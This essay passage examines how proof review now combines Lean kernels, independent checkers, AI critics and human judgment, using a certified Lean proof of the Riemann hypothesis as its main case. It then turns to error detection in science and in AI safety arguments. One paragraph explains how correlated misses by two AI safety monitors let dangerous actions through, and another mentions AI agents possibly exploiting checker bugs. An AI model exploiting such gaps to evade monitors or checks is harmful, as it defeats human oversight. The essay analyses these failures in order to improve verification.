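A commenter on the post objected that nobody can measure ε for questions with no independent source of right answers. Another suggested paying larger teams of experts to spend longer on a sample of the questions. In mathematics, a proof assistant can often supply the right answer. Formalizing ordinary refereed papers would show how often people are wrong about the steps that mathematicians normally write. But to learn how often people are wrong in a debate, researchers would have to formalize the steps that trained debaters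 ask them to judge.

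## Arrangements that combine human review with formal checking

A referee used to do all the checking of a proof in one reading, but the work is now split. A kernel checks the steps, someone compares the code with the theorem, an AI system looks for counterexamples, and in one case authors have to explain their ideas on video. Most of these arrangements are less than a year old. The certification of the Riemann hypothesis has had the most thorough public trial so far.

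### The Riemann hypothesis in a day

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note and a Lean archive of 175,187 files. The note mentions some ingredients of the proof but doesn't give the argument. Maier (2026) writes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that Alpöge drafted a prose version with Claude that ran past 250,000 pages, and chose not to publish it. At ten pages an hour, a referee would need 25,000 hours, or more than twelve working years, to read that draft.

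Volunteers rebuilt the archive on their own machines instead. Sutherland kept a log of the first day:

| Time on 20 November (UTC) | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16:43 | Compile every file | No errors |
| About 18:17 | Replay every file through Lean's official kernel | Accepted |
| 19:05 | Check the whole proof with nanoda | Accepted after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads |
| 21:19 | Check the whole proof with con-leche and compare the statements | Accepted; the proof check took about three minutes on 64 threads |
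| About 21:55 | Check every file with lean4lean | Accepted, after five files needed a higher limit on computing steps |

The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean could not process the proof because they didn't support one kind of definition in it, so Sutherland had to use a newer version of con-leche. No checker rejected a step. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran a separate set of checks, starting from Alpöge's archive. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all of them had finished without errors by 21 November.

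That day the Lean and Mathlib communities announced their "full confidence" in the proof. By then dozens of people had compiled it and produced the same export, a plain data file containing the finished proof. The volunteers ran the independent checkers on this file, so malicious code hidden in the Lean source could not have interfered. Some of the slowest runs were still going. According to Maier, Lean's official kernel had already accepted the files one by one, but by the next morning it had not finished checking the exported file.

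The checking was quick but needed large machines. The exported proof is about 62 gigabytes, and Sutherland recommends roughly 100 gigabytes of memory for the full check. Checking became much easier on 25 November, when Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted the rewritten proof in a five-hour run.

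### What people still had to judge

None of these programs could determine whether the theorem was really the Riemann hypothesis, the first of Buzzard's four questions about a Lean proof. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, an unsigned web page, reprints the list of axioms and the about twenty lines of formal statements that a person has to read to decide. The definitions those lines use are in mathlib.

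The formal statement about the zeta function was in mathlib long before the proof. A journal had accepted the paper that reported it, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025), 17 months before the proof. So experts had approved the statement, but not the proof.

Alpöge's archive also proves three statements about Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function. These statements were new, so they needed a fresh reading. One of them says that any zero whose real part is more than 0 and less than 1 has real part 1/2. "More than 0" is important here. One of the simplest of these functions adds up 1/nˢ over the odd numbers only, and it equals

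(1 − 2^(−s)) · ζ(s)

The bracket is zero at s = 2πi/ln 2 (about 9.06i), where the real part is 0, so the statement would have been false if it had said "at least 0". Someone would have noticed that mistake, because Lean would never have accepted a proof. A statement that is too weak, such as one that leaves out some of the functions, is more dangerous, because Lean would accept a correct proof of it and readers would think more had been proved than actually was.

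The volunteers also had to decide which checkers to rely on. Joachim Breitner had only just created con-leche. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in 2026 of bugs that people found with the help of AI in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent exploit such a bug without being asked to.

Extra checkers may add less protection than their number suggests. After the false Collatz disproof, Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compared the extra checker to a spare car that you tow everywhere and that fails when the first one does. His description of the record was fair at the time, but the newest version of nanoda would have rejected the Collatz disproof. He also wrote before con-leche, whose formal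 proof of consistency gives a reason to trust it that doesn't depend on its having caught errors before.

### Comparing Lean code with the paper

Most theorems have no existing statement in mathlib. When a paper comes with Lean code, a reader has to check whether the two match, and few mathematicians can do this easily. In August, Tao (2026) announced in *Palomar* that a registry of the same name was open for submissions. The registry is meant to help people who don't know Lean judge Lean-verified results. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, give standard prompts for having AI formalize a self-contained paper of up to 150 pages, but insist that mathematicians learn to read the resulting statements themselves.

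A team at ETH Zurich under Martin Vechev built HumanLean. 新智元 reports that the tool uses AI to help a reader check a proof, trace the theorems and assumptions the proof cites, and find differences between the code and the prose. The reader then decides whether a difference matters.

Many differences won't matter. When Google DeepMind's system translated a 2026 paper on quantum computing, it recorded four possible discrepancies and reported that none affected the paper's algorithm or running time. A reader who has to go through many such notes may start to skim them.

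Missed differences are the more serious risk, and it is unclear how often HumanLean misses one. A tool that caught 90% of the 38 or so mismatches that Buzzard found in OpenAI's papers would miss about four, and a reader who relied on it would have little reason to check them. This kind of reliance went badly in Meta's textbook project, which checked its translations mainly with other AI systems.

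### AI objections before submission

Formalization is still more work than most papers justify, so some mathematicians prefer an easier check. Castillo-Ramirez suggests that journals offer an AI check when authors submit a paper and ask referees to examine any concrete objections it produces. Confirming a counterexample is much quicker than certifying a whole paper. Gehrunger, writing for Proofs and Prompts, recommends that authors run such a check earlier, before they post a manuscript, and says that many colleagues already do.

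False alarms seem manageable. When Bianchi and colleagues checked 316 objections that GPT-5 had raised to 60 papers on AI, they rejected 53, fewer than one per paper. But an objection to a research proof may take far longer to judge than one to a table of results.

The errors that AI misses are harder to deal with. The same system found only 60% of the mistakes the researchers planted. Suppose a journal's AI check also finds 60% of serious faults, and a referee who reads the whole paper would find half. If the referee only rules on the AI's objections, and always rules correctly, the journal catches 60%. If the referee also reads the paper, and tends to miss different errors from the AI, the journal catches about 80%. Journals short of referees will be tempted to have them rule only on the AI's objections.

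That calculation assumes that people and AI systems miss different errors. Michael Rozynski, commenting on Castillo-Ramirez's post, pointed out that the models have learned from a literature that contains mistakes, so they may accept errors that mathematicians also accept. Another commenter replied that later training corrects many of these errors. Both could be right, and measuring how many errors people and AI systems both miss would require trials with known errors.

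Sending an unpublished manuscript to an AI company also raises a question of confidentiality. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, offered authors optional AI feedback for its 2026 edition. The organizers had to promise that nobody would log, store or train on the papers. For 2027 the conference avoids much of the problem by making every submission public.

### Explaining a proof on video

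STOC's 2027 rules are mainly about whether authors understand their papers. According to *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write a paper on an important open problem without understanding the problem or the field. The 99-member committee expected more submissions, including more mediocre ones, and talks by speakers who couldn't answer basic questions.

STOC limited each author to five papers, made authors' names visible to reviewers and required a video for every submission. Its *Author Video Instructions* call for 20 to 30 minutes on the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the difficulties the authors overcame. AI may help with the slides, but a human author has to give the talk. The video can't correct an error in the paper or supply a missing proof. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper because of a poor talk without considering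 the paper's technical merits.

The conference won't announce its decisions until February 2027, so it is too early to say how well the videos work. The rules did not keep the number of submissions down. STOC's public list has 1,665 papers, while the committee had guessed it might receive 1,200 to 1,600, and each of the two previous years had about 800. Watching every video once would take between 555 and 830 hours, which is only six to eight hours for each committee member, but on top of reading the papers.

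How well someone explains a proof in a talk is weak evidence of whether the proof is correct. Nick Katz attended Wiles's lectures on Fermat's Last Theorem without noticing the flaw he later exposed as a referee. Alpöge could not have explained the whole proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, and Scholze says that when he issued his challenge to the Lean community, he didn't understand why his own argument worked, but both proofs were correct. The video may still be a sensible way to choose conference talks, which is one of the committee's aims.

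Removing anonymity could make the checking worse, because Greiffenhagen's editors said that referees check established authors less closely. But the committee wants authors to stand behind their work, and naming them makes it easier to avoid conflicts of interest. First Proof instead hid which AI system had written each solution.

### Fukui's claim that review moves

Fukui argues that these changes give peer review a new role. Once mathematicians have agreed on a formal statement, a kernel can check, without a referee, whether a proof establishes it. The human work shifts to choosing the statement beforehand and understanding the proof afterwards, which Fukui calls "the real review" and "the real scholarship" respectively.

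The Riemann hypothesis fits this description well. Mathematicians had argued about the formal statement years before the proof was certified, and they began working to understand the proof afterward. Rubinstein released a 265-page guide, written with several AI systems, that reduces the proof's central inequality to thirteen hypotheses but doesn't fully prove any of them. Three days after the certification, three mathematicians proposed a public collaboration to produce a proof that people can read.

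Fukui wants a public registry of famous open problems, each with an agreed formal statement, where anyone could submit a proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, requires publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance. Fukui considers these rules out of date for any problem the registry could include.

But few papers are like this one. Fukui concedes that ordinary papers don't come with statements registered in advance, and that somebody still has to judge whether the result matters. Alex Kontorovich similarly told the Simons Foundation that Lean will certify that 17 + 18 = 35 but can't judge whether that is interesting. Even in Alpöge's archive, the statements about Dirichlet L-functions arrived together with their proofs, so the people checking them had to review the statements after the proofs were written rather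 than beforehand.

A deeper objection is that understanding can't wait until the end. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), the mathematician Henry Cohn argues that people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. If so, mathematicians can't reliably choose the right statement first and leave the understanding for later. The history of Euler's formula for solids supports his argument, since mathematicians discovered which solids it applies to largely by studying proofs and counterexamples. By contrast, mathematicians had already had 167 years to get the statement of the Riemann hypothesis right.

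It is also unclear who will do the explaining. In *This is normal bad work*, Huiberts (2026) says that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain which steps are new and which are known, and that journals normally send a paper back until its author has done so. Huiberts accuses OpenAI of leaving this duty to others. Volunteers have since started to rewrite OpenAI's papers, which can be hard to follow and lack citations, according to the call for help in *oai-math-revised* (Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026). A referee could have insisted on these revisions before publication. Formal checking hadn't covered all of the papers either, and Xena notes that three without Lean code have been retracted because of a sign error.

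An author's reputation affects how closely referees read a proof, and it may also affect whether anyone runs the program that checks it. The kernel would return the same result on the same files from an unknown author, but Fukui admits that dozens of people might not have volunteered their machines overnight for someone they had never heard of.

I think Fukui is right about a famous problem whose statement experts settled long ago. For an ordinary paper, someone still has to do most of a referee's old job, with the important exception of checking each step.

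### Work that nobody can formalize

Fukui limits the argument to claims that people can state formally, but most expert review concerns claims about the world. In medicine or psychology, the nearest thing to a proof assistant's kernel is a program that repeats the published analysis on open data. Running it can reveal a mistake in the calculation, but not whether a questionnaire measured what its designers intended.

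A safety argument for an AI system also combines steps a computer can check with assumptions people have to test. Suppose a developer reports that two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions, and concludes that only 1% get past both. A computer can confirm that 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, but multiplying is valid only if the monitors' misses are independent. If both monitors miss the same actions, 10% get past. A proof assistant can't determine which is true, so someone has to test the monitors together. Policy advice is often harder to check. A forecast about a new tax depends on how people will respond, and a government may not be able to separate the effect of the tax from everything else that happened that year.

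Registered reports are science's version of agreeing on the statement first. A journal reviews the question and methods before the researchers collect any data, and promises to publish whatever they find. Anne Scheel and colleagues reported in 2021 that 44% of registered reports in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Researchers may choose this format for riskier ideas, which would explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. So reviewing the question beforehand can help even where no kernel can check the answer.

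The evidence on how well reviewers outside mathematics detect errors is mixed. Mathematics is unusually easy to check, because nearly the whole argument is on the page and a single counterexample can end a dispute. If experts still overlook faulty proofs for decades, experts who also have to trust somebody's data might do worse. The planted-error trial at the BMJ, where reviewers missed most of the serious errors, is consistent with this view. So is the low agreement that Peter Rothwell and Christopher Martyn found in 2000 between referees at two clinical neuroscience journals, although agreement isn't the same as accuracy.

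Journal refereeing is poor evidence of how well people can check work when that is their job. Referees are usually unpaid, top journals consider a result's importance first, and many referees read only the parts that look difficult. The Hard2Verify graders, who had to judge every step, caught about 97% of the flawed solutions, though a reviewer reading a long safety report may catch a much smaller share of the flaws.

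Outside mathematics, older results from code review suggest that reviewers' instructions make a large difference. In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM described formal inspections, in which a small team with assigned roles goes through a program looking only for errors. In one business program, inspections found 82% of the errors discovered by the end of testing. Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird studied ordinary review, which is looser, at Microsoft in 2013. Programmers and managers said its main purpose was to find defects, but most reviewers, like most referees, were doing several jobs at once, and only about one comment in seven concerned a defect.

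Neither figure applies directly to policy advice. Fagan's 82% doesn't count errors that nobody ever found, and programmers can test their code by running it, a check that policy advisers lack.

AI critics can help human checkers focus by giving them something specific to judge. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI had people insert bugs into code and trained a model to find them. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. It also found hundreds of errors in training examples that people had rated flawless, most of which had nothing to do with code. But it sometimes invented problems. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. Current models are far stronger, so these results no longer show how capable AI critics are. But Castillo-Ramirez now proposes the same division of work for journals, and Nie and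 colleagues use a similar one in their one-sided filter.

The optimistic argument is about effort and the pessimistic one is about the difficulty of the task, so both can be true. A professional reviewer of safety arguments would put in more effort than a referee, but the claims would be much harder to settle. Neither the referees' record nor the Hard2Verify graders' gives a detection rate for that job. An organization could estimate one by planting faults in realistic safety arguments, such as an unjustified claim that two monitors fail independently. The estimate would cover only the kinds of fault someone thought to plant, and outside mathematics there is often no later formalization to reveal the others.
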